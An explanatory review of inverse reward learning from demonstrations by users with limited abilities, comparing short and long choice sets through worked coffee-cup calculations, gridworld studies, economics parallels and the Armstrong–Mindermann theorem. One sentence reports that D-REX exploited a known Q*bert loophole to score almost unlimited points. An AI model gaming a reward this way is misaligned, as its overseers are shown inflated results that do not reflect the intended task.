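In Jonnavittula and Losey's (2021) coffee cup example, the user wants to keep the cup level, but with her joystick she can only keep it from turning completely over. She spills coffee in every demonstration, and a robot that assumes she could have shown it any motion learns to spill coffee too.

Jonnavittula and Losey propose that the robot compare the user's demonstration only with motions similar to it or simpler to produce. If those motions would have spilled more, she was probably holding the cup as level as she could, which suggests that she wants it level. The robot can then carry the cup level even though she has never demonstrated this.

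This changes only the choice set $\Xi$ in the standard update. $\Xi_H$ is the set of motions the user can actually produce, and $\Xi_R$ is the robot's estimate of that set, which it uses in the update.

### How the robot's list changes what it learns

A hypothetical calculation shows how much the robot's inference depends on the list of reward functions it considers. Suppose the user spills 75% of the coffee and the robot considers two reward functions. "Upright" is minus the fraction spilled, and "spill" is the fraction spilled. The robot initially gives each a probability of 50%, and $\beta$ is 5.

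If the robot assumes she could have spilled 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, her demonstration looks like a poor attempt at keeping the cup level. Under the Boltzmann model, a person who wants the cup upright has only a 1.7% chance of choosing to spill 75%, while a person who wants to spill coffee has a 20.5% chance, because only one of the five options spills more. The robot's belief that she wants the cup upright therefore falls to 7.6%, and to about 1 in 1,800 after three such demonstrations.

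If the robot instead assumes that her only options were to spill 75% or 100%, the same demonstration is the more level of the two. The robot's belief that she wants the cup upright then rises to 77.7% after one demonstration and 97.7% after three.

| Spills the robot assumes were possible | Belief in "upright" after one demonstration | After three |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% | 7.6% | 0.055% |
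| 50, 75 and 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 75 and 100% | 77.7% | 97.7% |
| 75% only | 50% | 50% |

For evenly spaced lists like these, one demonstration makes the odds of "upright" against "spill" equal to $\exp(2\beta(m - s))$, where $m$ is the midpoint of the list and $s$ is the fraction she spilled. The robot favours "upright" if she spilled less than the midpoint and "spill" if she spilled more. A higher $\beta$ makes it more certain of that choice. With the full list and $\beta = 10$, belief in "upright" falls to 0.7% after one demonstration, so assuming she is more skilled makes the robot's error worse. Jonnavittula and Losey likewise note that in their version of the example the robot prefers the wrong reward for any $\beta$ above zero.

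The robot may do even worse than the user, who saved a quarter of her coffee. It plans for the highest average reward. When "upright" has less than half of the probability, that average rises with every drop spilled, so the best plan is to empty the cup. When "upright" has more than half, the best plan is to spill nothing.

### Too much credit or too little

Abilities vary so much between users of assistive robots that Jonnavittula and Losey expect the robot's list of what a user can do to be wrong, so they ask which kind of mistake does less harm. A robot overestimates the user if its list contains everything she can do and more, and underestimates her if it contains only some of what she can do.

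Their first three results rest on strong assumptions. The user is perfectly rational (an infinite $\beta$), so she always shows the best motion she can produce. A demonstration therefore rules out every reward function that favours another motion on the robot's list. No two motions earn the same reward. The list also includes the motion she demonstrated, which is easy to arrange because the robot has just seen it.

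Proposition 1 concerns the robot's confidence, which the paper measures by entropy. Compared with a robot that knows the user's real choice set, one that overestimates what she can do becomes too confident and one that underestimates it stays too uncertain, although in the limiting case either can be as confident as the robot that knows the real set. Each motion added to the choice set might score higher than her demonstration, so a larger set leaves fewer reward functions that fit what she did. The paper calls an overconfident robot "risk-seeking" and an underconfident one "risk-averse", but both terms describe the robot's beliefs, not the risks it takes when it acts.

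The invented example shows the same pattern with $\beta = 5$. Suppose the user can only spill 75% or 100%. After one demonstration, a robot that models only these two options has an entropy of 0.77 bits. A robot that uses the five-option list has an entropy of 0.39 bits, so it is wrong and also more confident.

Proposition 1 also needs a reasonably even prior, a condition missing from the proof. Suppose the robot starts with one candidate at 98% and two at 1% each. If a longer list rules out the favourite, the two remaining candidates are equally likely and entropy rises from 0.16 bits to 1 bit, so the robot is less certain which candidate is right even though it has fewer to choose from.

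Proposition 2 describes the worst that can happen when the robot overestimates the user. The robot's list of motions she could make includes one that she would have preferred but cannot produce, such as carrying the cup level. Her demonstration is then not the best motion on the list by her true reward function. If the robot assumes she is perfectly rational, it gives that function a probability of zero, and it can become certain of another reward function by which the demonstration is the best. Further demonstrations can't repair the error, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero.

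Proposition 3 describes the worst case for underestimating, in which the robot's list contains only the motion she demonstrated. That motion is then the best on the list under every reward function, so the demonstration does not change the robot's belief, as the last row of the table shows.

The same assumptions support the stronger conclusion that a robot underestimating what the user can do will never assign her true reward function a lower probability than it did at the start. If her demonstration is the best of everything she can do, it is also the best of any smaller set of options that includes it, so her true reward function remains consistent with every demonstration.

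That guarantee no longer holds when people make mistakes. Suppose she can spill as little as 50% but spills 75% on a bad morning. The robot underestimates her because its list contains only 50% and 75%, and she could also have dropped the cup. Even so, with $\beta = 5$, its belief in "upright" falls from 50% to 22.3%.

Comparing worst cases also doesn't show which mistake is worse on average. Freedman and colleagues had suggested erring the other way, towards a large choice set. Underestimating the user's options slows learning from skilled users in particular. If a user carries the cup perfectly level, a robot with the five-option list reaches 99.3% belief in "upright" after one demonstration. A robot whose list includes only spilling 0 or 25% reaches 77.7%, and needs three demonstrations to pass 95%.

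A robot that has learned nothing can still do harm. When the robot gives each of the two reward functions a 50% probability, they cancel out and every motion scores zero, so the planner ranks an upside-down cup equal to a level one. Uncertainty protects the user only if the robot responds to it, for example by asking her or leaving the cup on the table.

### Waiting for the user to show her limits

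The robot could try to avoid both mistakes by watching until the user has shown it everything she can do. This would take too long because she gives demonstrations to teach the task, so she rarely shows the robot her worst attempts (Proposition 4).

For this result, Jonnavittula and Losey drop perfect rationality and return to a Boltzmann-rational user. They scale the rewards so that her best motion scores 1 and her worst scores 0. If she can produce $|\Xi_H|$ different motions, the probability that her worst one appears anywhere in $N$ demonstrations is at most:

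$$1 - \left[\frac{|\Xi_H| - 2 + e^\beta}{|\Xi_H| - 1 + e^\beta}\right]^N$$

Suppose she can do only two things, tilt the cup or flip it over. With $\beta = 5$, she flips it in about one demonstration in 150. The chance that the robot has seen a flip is about 3% after five demonstrations, 29% after 50, and just under half after 100. More options make the wait longer. If she could produce 100 different motions, the chance after 50 demonstrations would be at most 18%.

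### Generating motions she could have made

The robot therefore has to build its list, $\Xi_R$, from the few demonstrations it has. The algorithm puts those demonstrations in the list, adds alternatives to each and then applies the update. Jonnavittula and Losey describe three kinds of alternative, each meant to require no more ability than the user has already shown.

One kind adds noise to the demonstration, to represent small slips such as pushing the joystick up instead of right:

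$$\xi' = \xi + A\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is a random number or list of numbers, and $A$ sets the shape of the change, such as a bend in part of the path.

Another kind uses sparser inputs, to represent what would have happened if the user had put less effort into steering. Write $U$ for the sequence of her joystick inputs and $g(U)$ for the motion that results from them. The robot looks for the inputs that minimize:

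$$\|\xi - g(U)\|^2 + \lambda \, \|U\|_1^2$$

The left-hand term keeps the new motion close to the demonstration. The other adds up the sizes of all the inputs and squares the total, so it favors less input. $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. A value near zero nearly reproduces the demonstration, while a very large one leaves almost no joystick input.

Adding up the sizes tends to remove small inputs instead of shrinking all of them in proportion. Suppose, in a much simplified case, that the user makes one push of size 1 to carry the cup and another of size 0.2 to straighten it, and that each push moves the arm by an amount equal to its size. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the best solution shortens the carrying push to 0.8 and removes the straightening push. This gives the robot an alternative in which the cup still crosses the table but stays tilted. Compared with this alternative, the user's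 demonstration suggests that she cares about keeping the cup level.

The remaining kind uses steadier inputs. Holding a cup level while moving it means moving the arm, straightening the cup and moving the arm again, and Jonnavittula and Losey reason that it is easier to keep pushing the same way. The robot therefore penalizes changes between each input, $u^t$, and the one before it:

$$\|\xi - g(U)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_t \|u^t - u^{t-1}\|^2$$

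At a very high $\lambda$, the user would hold the joystick in one position throughout.

The formulas for sparser and steadier inputs search over the user's joystick inputs, and $g$ includes the rules by which the device turns those inputs into motion. If her joystick cannot move the arm diagonally, none of the alternatives these formulas produce will contain a diagonal movement. This is an advantage over listing every path the arm could take, provided that the robot has recorded her inputs and has an accurate model of the device. The noisy alternatives may include motions that no joystick input could produce, because the noise changes the arm's path directly.

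*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) also uses imagined alternatives, but without rewards. It trains a robot on actions the person may have intended but did not show.

### Why random slips are not enough

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) had already introduced a method, D-REX, based on comparing a demonstration with noisier versions of itself. The robot first copies the demonstrations by behaviour cloning. It then runs the copied behaviour with increasing amounts of noise, replacing a quarter of its actions with random ones, then half, and so on. D-REX assumes that noisier runs are worse, so it can rank the runs without anyone judging them. It trains a neural network to give higher total reward to the less noisy run in each pair, then uses reinforcement learning to find behaviour that earns a high reward.

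The ranking also rules out a reward of zero for everything, which would score every run the same. Brown and his co-authors prove that a robot can outperform its teacher if the teacher falls far enough short of the best behaviour and the learned reward is accurate enough.

D-REX beat the best demonstration on both of the simulated walking robots it was tested on and on six of seven Atari games, all except Pong. On HalfCheetah, one of the walking tasks, it scored more than five times as much as the demonstration. These scores are from the best of three training runs, and in the game Q*bert the program exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

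The demonstrators in these tests were programs whose training the researchers had stopped early. Brown and colleagues say that demonstrations by people with physical limitations or impairments might mislead ordinary inverse reward learning, but they did not test any such people. A limitation may also break the assumption that noise makes performance worse. If a property is equally common at every level of noise, D-REX tends to treat it as irrelevant. If a user spills most of the coffee in her own demonstration, and random pushes on the joystick also spill most of it, the ranking contains little evidence that she minds spilling it. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which presents a method for learning from demonstrators of varying skill, also questions whether performance falls steadily with noise in more complex tasks.

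Jonnavittula and Losey compare their algorithm with a simplified relative of D-REX that has no noise levels or ranking. The robot applies their usual update, but its list of alternatives contains only noisy deformations. In the invented example, noise might be equally likely to make the cup spill 25 points more or 25 points less. The list would then be 50, 75 and 100%, and the robot would still be at 50% after any number of demonstrations. Sparser and steadier inputs can help because they leave out the corrections that kept the coffee in the cup, so they mostly produce alternatives that spill more.

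Independent evidence suggests that noise can fail as a guide when the control device limits the teacher. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, collected demonstrations for a robot arm with a mode-switching joystick that moved it along one axis at a time. The arm had to pick up an object and put it down somewhere else. In simulation, a more recent method that ranks demonstrations by added noise failed to learn the task. Behaviour cloning succeeded, but it copied the slow, segmented motion, and the real arm took 100 seconds.

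Their own method took 12 seconds. It gives each situation a reward based on how soon the demonstrator went on to reach the goal, regardless of the actions used. As the robot practises, it passes through unfamiliar situations. The method fills in rewards for these if it has high-confidence estimates for the situations before and after them. In a small grid world where the robot could move diagonally but the demonstrator could not, only the full version of this method found the diagonal shortcut.

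This method works well if the device has only slowed the user down. But it needs a clear goal, and it assumes that arriving sooner is better. A user who moves her coffee along a longer path to keep it level wants something that time to the goal doesn't measure. Li, Jain and colleagues also assume that the demonstrator is competent and makes the best use of the actions the device allows.

Later work from Losey's laboratory still compares the person's actions with nearby alternatives. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) train a neural network to score what the person did above deformed versions of it. The robot needs no list of features, but the person's actions must still be better than the nearby alternatives, which a user's limitation can prevent.

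### Four simulated users

Before testing the algorithm on people, Jonnavittula and Losey tried it on simulated users who were neither perfectly rational nor able to do everything the robot could.

| Environment | What the user wants | What limits the user |
|---|---|---|
| Lavaworld | To steer a point to a goal without touching lava | Sees only a limited distance |
| Cartpole | To keep a pole balanced upright | Can change the input only so often |
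| Lander | To land a craft on the moon | Can change the input only so often |
| Swarm | To get three race cars through an obstacle course | Controls one car at a time while all three move |

Lavaworld is unusual because the user has no trouble with control. She goes near the lava because she sees it too late, and a robot that assumes she saw it from the start may infer that she doesn't mind it. Swarm is like a joystick with modes, except that the parts the user isn't controlling keep moving.

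The researchers compared four robots. The first had the user's real choice set and served as the standard for the others. The second used ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and assumed the user could have shown any motion. The third used the noise-only list, and the fourth used the full algorithm. The simulated users varied in how reliably they chose better options, from low to high $\beta$.

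Across the four environments, the full algorithm recovered the users' goals from their flawed demonstrations. The robot that assumed unlimited ability was more confident than the one given the real choice set, while the two that underestimated the user were less confident. The pattern in Proposition 1 therefore held for noisy users too, although the proof covers only perfect ones.

These tests measured how much probability the robot gave to the user's true reward function, so that function had to be among the candidates. They don't show what happens when the user wants something the designer left off the list.

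### Ten students and a robot arm

The study with people used a seven-joint Franka Emika arm and a two-axis joystick. The researchers recruited ten students at Virginia Tech, with an average age of 22, and made three tasks too hard to demonstrate properly:

- In one, participants had to drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle. The arm needed to rotate to get around it, but the joystick controlled only the gripper's position.
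- In another, they had to stack a marker carefully while the researchers added noise to the robot's motion.
- In the coffee task, the software linked sideways movement to rotation, so moving the cup across the table also tilted it.

Each participant gave three to five demonstrations of each task. The researchers used these demonstrations to train a robot with each of three methods: standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the noise-only list and the full algorithm. The participants then watched the behavior learned with each method, in an order that varied from person to person.

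The researchers measured the robot's belief in the true reward and its regret. Regret is the reward of the motion the participant wanted minus the reward of the motion the robot learned, so zero means the robot did as well as possible. The full algorithm gave higher belief and lower regret than both alternatives. The standard method reproduced the faults in the demonstrations. The noise-only robot's weaker results support the argument that the list should include simpler motions as well as similar ones.

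Participants rated each method on a seven-point scale for whether the robot had learned the task, made sense in its behaviour and gone beyond their demonstrations, and whether they would trust it and use it again. The full algorithm scored significantly higher than both baselines ($p < 0.01$). One participant called it "by far the best and the only one I would trust".

The comparison is well controlled, since every method learned from the same people's demonstrations. It is good evidence that the robot can infer what a person is trying to do despite an obstacle that the researchers introduced. But the researchers chose the obstacles and knew exactly how they worked. They also had to specify the true reward to calculate regret, so the participants were trying to show a goal the researchers already knew rather than a preference of their own.

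Software that tilts the cup during sideways movement does so for every participant, morning and evening. A disabled user's difficulties are seldom so uniform. Her grip may weaken halfway through her third demonstration, and the robot would then need a different list of alternatives for each demonstration. The algorithm instead pools the alternatives from all of them into a single list. The robot therefore judges her worst attempt against options that include her best, even if she was by then too tired to repeat it.

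### Users the algorithm could misread

The guarantees for underestimating apply only if the robot's list contains nothing beyond the user's ability. The algorithm tries to ensure this by generating simpler motions, but motions that are simpler for most people may be harder for a particular user. A user with a tremor cannot hold a joystick still, so she could not have given a steadier input. Someone who operates a robot by breath may likewise be unable to give a steady soft puff.

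In the coffee example, suppose a woman with a tremor cannot spill less than 75%. The robot compares her demonstration with a steadier version it generates, which would have spilled only 50%. This overestimates her ability, although the method is meant to do the opposite. The robot's belief that she wants the cup upright falls to 22.3% after one demonstration and 2.3% after three. The robot could avoid this by first measuring which inputs she can produce, much as Gopinath and colleagues measured how reliably people could produce each kind of breath.

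Someone also has to tune the algorithm's parameters, including the amount and shape of the noise and the value of $\lambda$ in each formula. Jonnavittula and Losey acknowledge this, and that the best kinds of alternative may depend on the task and surroundings. In the table above, adding one option to the list, a spill of 50%, reduced belief in "upright" from 77.7% to 50%. A researcher who knows the right answer can adjust the settings until the robot finds it, but nobody can do that in a new user's home, where the demonstration is meant to show what she wants.

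The algorithm can also infer the wrong goal from a skilled user who demonstrates exactly what she wants. Suppose a woman wants to pour three quarters of her coffee into a flask and keep the rest, and demonstrates this perfectly three times. If the robot compares her motion only with spilling everything, and its only candidate goals are "upright" and "spill", it assigns a 97.7% probability to "upright" and so pours nothing.

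Adding the right reward function to the candidates does not solve this. Suppose the robot also considers "pour out three quarters", which scores a motion lower the further it is from 75%, and that all three candidates start with equal probability. With the five-option list, the robot's belief in the new candidate reaches 73% after one demonstration and 96% after three. With only 75 and 100% on the list, "pour out three quarters" and "upright" tie at 44% each and stay tied however often she repeats the motion, because she is just as likely to choose 75% over 100% under one as under the other. The robot can tell them apart only if the list includes an option that spills less, but if she could not have spilled less, including that option makes the robot misread her again.

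## Is it safer to overestimate or underestimate what the user can do?

Jonnavittula and Losey advise keeping the robot's list short, but Freedman and colleagues suggest a long one. They ran simulations in which they made the robot's list wrong in five different ways and measured how much each error reduced the reward.

The simulations use 20-by-20 grids in which some squares contain lava. Every path starts in the top left corner, and the goal is in the bottom right. The robot knows how much the user values the goal, but has to learn from one demonstration how she feels about lava and extra steps. The simulated user always demonstrates the best path open to her.

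The researchers used four grids. For each, they collected every path that would be best under at least one candidate reward function, then drew two random selections of these paths. One was the user's real choice set, and the other was the robot's list of what she could do. They drew six pairs per grid for each kind of error, for a total of 24 trials per kind.

Each class of error has a letter and a number. The letter shows whether the user can produce the path that best matches what she really wants, out of all the paths on the robot's list and the list of her real options. The number shows how the two lists differ.

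| Class | The robot's list | Can she produce the best path? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out some of her options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options she doesn't have | Yes | -0.04 |
| A3 | Leaves out some and adds others | Yes | -0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options she doesn't have | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Leaves out some and adds others | No | 2.059 |

There is no class B1, because a list that adds nothing to her real options can't contain a path better than her best. The negative figures mean the wrong list helped slightly.

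Median regret was 0 in every class, so a wrong list often made no difference to how well the robot acted. The high average for B3 comes from a few very bad trials. The worst had a regret of 24.7, half the total for all 24 trials. Without it, the average would still be about 1.07, more than four times B2's average.

Freedman and colleagues left out trials in which the user's demonstration was missing from the robot's list of possible motions. Such a demonstration shows that the list is wrong, and they say the robot should then fall back on some safe behaviour. Jonnavittula and Losey's algorithm automatically adds every demonstration to the list, so it can't detect errors this way.

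### How a robot can learn the opposite of the truth

The worst results in B3 occur when the user's demonstration is the worst path on the robot's list. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, the user dislikes lava and delay but has only two paths, both poor, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list omits her other path but includes shorter paths and paths with less lava. Her demonstration is the longest path on the list and crosses the most lava, so the robot infers that she wants as much delay and lava as possible.

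When the robot's list contained both of her real paths and a few others (a case of B2), the robot worked out that she disliked lava. It still concluded that she liked long journeys, because the list included shorter paths with the same amount of lava.

A user who is physically able to show the best path may still not think of it. In a fifth grid, Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who considers only paths that end at the goal, since people often take "goal" to mean the place where one stops. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several, so its list included a path that avoided the lava entirely and ended somewhere else. The simulated person never considered that path and demonstrated a long one through lava.

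The robot treated the lava-free path as one she had considered and rejected. Its regret was 0.666, nearly three times the average for B2. Its belief was also less certain than it would have been with the right list (an entropy change of -0.614), so a robot can act badly even when it is underconfident.

### How good is the evidence for a long list?

Freedman and colleagues give two reasons for erring towards a long list. A long list makes A2, where regret tended to be negative, more likely. It also makes B3 less likely, because B3 can only occur when the robot's list leaves out something the user can do.

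The average gain in A2 was only 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.49 across trials, so it is weak evidence of a benefit. The results for A1 and A2 are also exact mirror images, and Freedman and colleagues prove why this can happen. Suppose the user would give the same demonstration whichever of two lists described her real options. Swapping her list with the robot's then turns any loss into an equal gain, so the expected regret is zero if both arrangements are equally likely. A1 and A2 therefore give no general reason to prefer a long list or a short one.

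The danger of B3 is a better reason, although the evidence for it comes from a few trials with random lists. Freedman and colleagues themselves call random selection unrealistic. A joystick doesn't remove motions at random, and it may remove every motion that needs two movements at once. Those may be the motions the user wants most.

### The two studies also disagree about confidence

The gridworlds showed the reverse of Jonnavittula and Losey's Proposition 1, which links overconfidence to lists that are too long. In A1, where the robot's list was too short, its entropy was on average 0.256 too low, which means it was overconfident. In A2 and B2, where the list was too long, the robot tended to be underconfident.

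One possible explanation, which neither team offers, is that the proposition assumes an infinite $\beta$, in which case a longer list can only eliminate candidate reward functions. With a finite $\beta$, a longer list lowers the probability of the demonstration under every candidate, but by different amounts. If that probability falls most under the leading candidate, the belief becomes more even.

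In an invented example, a "careful" reward function counts only clearance from the user's face and a "hurried" one counts only time. Each starts with a probability of 50%, and $\beta$ is 1. The careful function scores a wide path 5 and a close path 0. The hurried function scores both 0 because they take equally long. The user demonstrates the wide path. If these are the only two paths on the list, the probability of the careful function rises to 66.5%.

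The robot's list might also include a very slow wide path, worth 5 to a careful person and -5 to a hurried one. A careful person would like both wide paths equally, so the path the user showed becomes half as likely under the careful reward function. A hurried person would almost never choose the slow path, so adding it hardly changes the shown path's probability under the hurried reward function. The longer list therefore makes the robot less confident, returning its belief in the careful reward function to 50%.

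Jonnavittula and Losey rule out ties like the ones in this example, but the ties don't cause the result. Changing two of the scores by 0.1 removes the ties, and the belief still falls from 65.4% to 50%.

A finite $\beta$ allows this reversal but doesn't guarantee it. Jonnavittula and Losey's simulated users had finite values of $\beta$, and the robots' confidence still matched the proposition. The outcome depends on which motions the longer list adds, so a designer can't rely on a short list to keep the robot cautious.

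### Which motions are on the list matters more than how many

A user who can't keep a cup level is in class B whenever the robot's list includes a more level motion than she can manage. Freedman and colleagues found that a long list helped slightly in A2, where the user can already show the best motion. For the user who can't keep the cup level, the same long list is a case of B2.

Grouping the earlier coffee figures into classes and adding one more list shows the value of her options to the robot. She can again spill only 75% or 100% of the coffee.

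| Spills on the robot's list | Class | Belief in "upright" after one demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 75 and 100% | None (the list is right) | 77.7% |
| 75% | A1 | 50% |
| 50 and 75% | B3 | 22.3% |
| 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% | B2 | 7.6% |
| 0, 25, 50 and 75% | B3 | 2.3% |

The woman with a tremor can't be in class B if she can do everything on a short list. But the robot's list for her, 50 and 75%, was meant to be cautious and is still mistaken. The mistake puts her in B3, the class with the highest regret in the gridworlds, although in this example it does less harm than the full list.

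Removing the 100% spill from the full list lowers belief in "upright" from 7.6% to 2.3%. This supports Freedman and colleagues' concern about leaving out motions worse than the one she demonstrated, since those motions are the evidence that she was trying. Jonnavittula and Losey's algorithm deliberately generates such motions, so the two teams' advice conflicts less than it seems to. The teams differ over better motions, which belong on the list only if she could have made them.

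### Economists have the same problem with shoppers

Economists use the same exponential formula to estimate what shoppers value, but they often don't know which products a shopper noticed or found in stock. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) says the most common approach is to assume that everyone chose from all the feasible products, or from a known subset of them, and that such assumptions probably bias the results in many applications.

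Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020) measured the bias with simulations in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*. A thousand simulated shoppers each made ten choices from up to five products, and their true weight on one product characteristic was 2. The estimation method assumed that all five products were always available. When 10% of shoppers were missing one product at random, the estimated weight was 0.22 too low. When 10% were missing their favourite and it was much better than their next choice, the estimate was 0.74 too low. As with classes A and B, the error is larger when the unavailable option is the one the person would have wanted.

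Short lists gave much more accurate estimates. With 30% of shoppers missing a product, assuming a full list put the estimate off by 26.3%, while listing only the products each shopper had bought put it off by between 0.6% and 1.2%. Short lists work because, in the exponential formula, the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available, so a comparison among some of a person's real options can still reveal their preferences.

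A shopper could certainly have bought the products on such a list, because she did buy them, but a robot that generates alternative motions has no such proof that the user could perform them. *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"* (Guevara, 2022) points out that the list must also satisfy a condition the survey initially missed, and that building the list from a person's own choices generally requires a correction.

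Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022) accepted this in *Correction for Craword, Griffith and Iaria (2021)* and gave an example. Suppose someone buys product 1 and then product 2. A list of products built from her purchases allows for her buying product 1 twice, but if she had done that, product 2 would not be on the list. The researcher should therefore compare her purchases only with sequences that would have produced the same list, such as product 2 and then product 1.

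Jonnavittula and Losey's robot also builds its list from the user's choices. If she had given one of the simpler demonstrations, the robot would have generated a different list. If the economists' rule is strictly applied, the robot can compare her demonstration only with motions that would have led to an identical list. If there are none, it learns nothing about her reward function from the demonstration. The statistical guarantee for short lists doesn't extend to this algorithm, but the algorithm may still work in practice. The economists' uncorrected lists performed well in their simulations, and the students' coffee demonstrations did lead the robot to the right goal.

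Guevara adds that past choices must be recent enough that the person's options have not changed since, and that there must be enough of them to give a reliable picture. A user who tires after three demonstrations may not be able to meet both requirements.

### Keeping more than one list

The robot doesn't have to settle on one list. Crawford and colleagues describe a popular approach in economics that gives each possible choice set a probability and averages over them. For a robot, with $C$ standing for a possible choice set, the probability of a demonstration becomes:

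$$P(\xi \mid r_\theta) = \sum_C P(\xi \mid r_\theta, C)\,P(C)$$

Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the coffee drinker can produce all five spills or only the 75% and 100% spills. After one demonstration of a 75% spill, its belief in "upright" is 65%. After three, it is 96%, if the robot assumes that her choice set is the same each time. Someone who wanted a level cup and could carry one would hardly ever spill 75% three times in a row, while someone who couldn't do better than 75% often would.

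If the robot starts 90% sure that she can produce all five spills, the figures are 31% and 84%. The initial estimate of her ability therefore matters most when she gives only one or two demonstrations. The calculation assumes that her ability stays the same and that she has only two possible goals. With more possible goals, the robot may not be able to tell a limitation from a preference using demonstrations alone.

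The computation needed for averaging also grows quickly. If there are ten possible motions, 512 choice sets contain the motion the user showed, and each additional motion doubles that number. Crawford and colleagues also point out that someone has to specify how likely each set is.

*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) uses a similar idea to work out what a robot partner can do. For each hypothesis about which actions the partner can carry out, it predicts how the partner and its companion would behave together, and compares the prediction with what they did. It too starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis, which for a person could come from a test of what she can do.

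### Using therapists' tests to predict what a person can reach

*GRACE* (Liu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) predicts how far a person can move their arm from assessments that occupational therapists already use. In the Action Research Arm Test, the person does tasks such as lifting objects of different sizes, pouring water and touching the top of their head. The Fugl-Meyer Assessment covers more complex arm movements, coordination and speed. One neural network compresses the scores into four numbers. Another takes those numbers and a posture, described by four shoulder and elbow angles, and predicts whether the person can reach that posture without help.

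To train the system, Liu and colleagues recruited 11 people aged 20 to 30. Each went through four conditions, one without restrictions and three in which resistance bands imitated limitations common after a stroke or with disorders such as cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis. An occupational therapist scored them, and motion-capture cameras recorded what they could reach. One recording failed, leaving 43 combinations of person and condition, which the researchers treated as 43 users.

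The system's predictions for users left out of training were significantly better than those of a model that ignored the scores. This remained true when the researchers left out all four of a participant's conditions, so the result doesn't depend on having seen the same person with different bands. The system also beat that model on conditions missing from its training data.

On a test that matters more for personal assistance, GRACE was not significantly better than the model that ignored the scores. The researchers trained it on ten people with the same condition and tested it on the eleventh. GRACE could distinguish different kinds of impairment, but there was no evidence that it could distinguish two people with the same kind. Liu and colleagues suggest adding other assessments.

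In simulated handover, exercise, dressing and bathing tasks, an optimistic version of GRACE let people do more for themselves than a conservative version, but succeeded less often. The conservative version counted a posture as reachable only if the model gave it a probability of at least 95%. A robot that overestimates someone's reach can leave an object where she can't get it, while one that underestimates it lets her do less than she can.

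Underestimating a user's ability can do lasting harm. Lagomarsino and Tassi (2025), in *Towards Online Robot Interaction Adaptation to Human Upper-limb Mobility Impairments*, warn of "learned non-use", in which a person gradually stops using an impaired arm and its condition worsens. A robot that does all the reaching may encourage this. A low estimate of the user's ability may therefore be the cautious choice when the robot interprets a demonstration, but the wrong one when it decides how much to help.

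Liu and colleagues also tested handovers with a real robot. Five of the original participants put the resistance bands back on and reached for a TV remote, a prescription bottle and a water bottle. The optimistic version of GRACE led to more successful handovers than a method that assumed everyone could reach 30 centimetres from a resting position. Participants also rated it better for sense of agency, physical effort and safety than a method that assumed a reach of 10 centimetres, and all five ranked it as the most personalized. An occupational therapist working with the team confirmed that the bands closely imitated real limitations. But bands don't reproduce years of adapting to an impairment, and none of these trials recruited anyone because they had one.

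GRACE chooses where to hold an object or when to ask someone to move, but it doesn't learn a reward function. A robot that does learn one could use the predictions during kinesthetic teaching to remove from its list any motion that would take the user's hand somewhere she can't reach. The 95% threshold would give a shorter list than the optimistic version.

The measurements are less suitable for joystick users. GRACE models the shoulder and elbow, and Liu and colleagues left out the part of the Action Research Arm Test that measures pinching. A joystick may need only small finger movements, so someone who can't lift her arm may still control one well. A calibration like the one Gopinath and colleagues used for breath would suit her better, with the robot's list built from the joystick inputs she produced.

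Even accurate measurements of each joint may not show what a person can do with her whole body. Lagomarsino and Tassi locked the elbows of ten healthy participants and had a robot hand them an object where someone without an impairment could comfortably take it. The participants still took it by twisting their trunks and raising their shoulders. A list based only on the elbow's range would have omitted those motions. Their system partly accounts for this by widening its estimate of a joint's range when the user exceeds the expected limit.

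## Can behaviour alone separate a preference from a limitation?

Suppose a woman steers a cup to her wheelchair tray with a joystick, and it always lands about 5 cm left of the middle. She may steer well and want it there, perhaps because it is easier to reach. Or she may want it in the middle, but her hand drifts left. A robot placing the cup on its own should put it left of the middle in the first case and in the middle in the second. Watching her do it again won't show which case is true, because both explanations predict the same motions.

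Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general this problem is. They divide a person's behaviour into two parts. The reward function $R$ describes what she wants. The planner $p$ turns that into action, and includes her skill, her physical limits and every kind of mistake she makes. (It is a model of the person, not the software that plans the robot's motion.) Together they produce her policy $\pi$:

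$$p(R) = \pi$$

The robot can observe only $\pi$, and has to work out both $p$ and $R$ from it.

### Five explanations for one drifting hand

| What she wants | How she turns it into action |
|---|---|
| The cup 5 cm left of the middle | Steers well |
| The cup in the middle | Steers well, except that her hand drifts 5 cm left |
| Nothing in particular | Makes the same movements whatever she wants |
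| To make exactly the movements she makes | Always takes the most rewarding next movement |
| The cup as far as possible from where it lands | Always picks the worst motion for her purpose |

The last three explanations are absurd, but they fit her behaviour as well as the other two, and similar explanations exist for any policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. They prove this in one line by choosing a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the policy. Behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function unless the robot assumes something about the planner.

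The theorem assumes that the robot already knows the person's policy and surroundings perfectly, so more demonstrations would not help. This makes the problem worse than the ambiguities researchers already knew about. Doubling every reward does not change what a person should do, so not knowing the scale of the rewards is harmless. Other ambiguities disappear if the robot can watch a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. But a robot that doesn't know how rational the person is may remain uncertain however many environments it sees.

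Suppose the robot starts out 80% sure that she wants the cup in the middle and 20% sure that she wants it on the left. Each demonstration is equally likely under both explanations, so after a thousand of them the robot is still 80% sure. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the theorem, compares this with two theories of gravity that make identical predictions. A physicist can use either theory, so it doesn't matter in practice which is more probable. But the robot has to choose where to put the cup, and that choice depends on which explanation is more probable.

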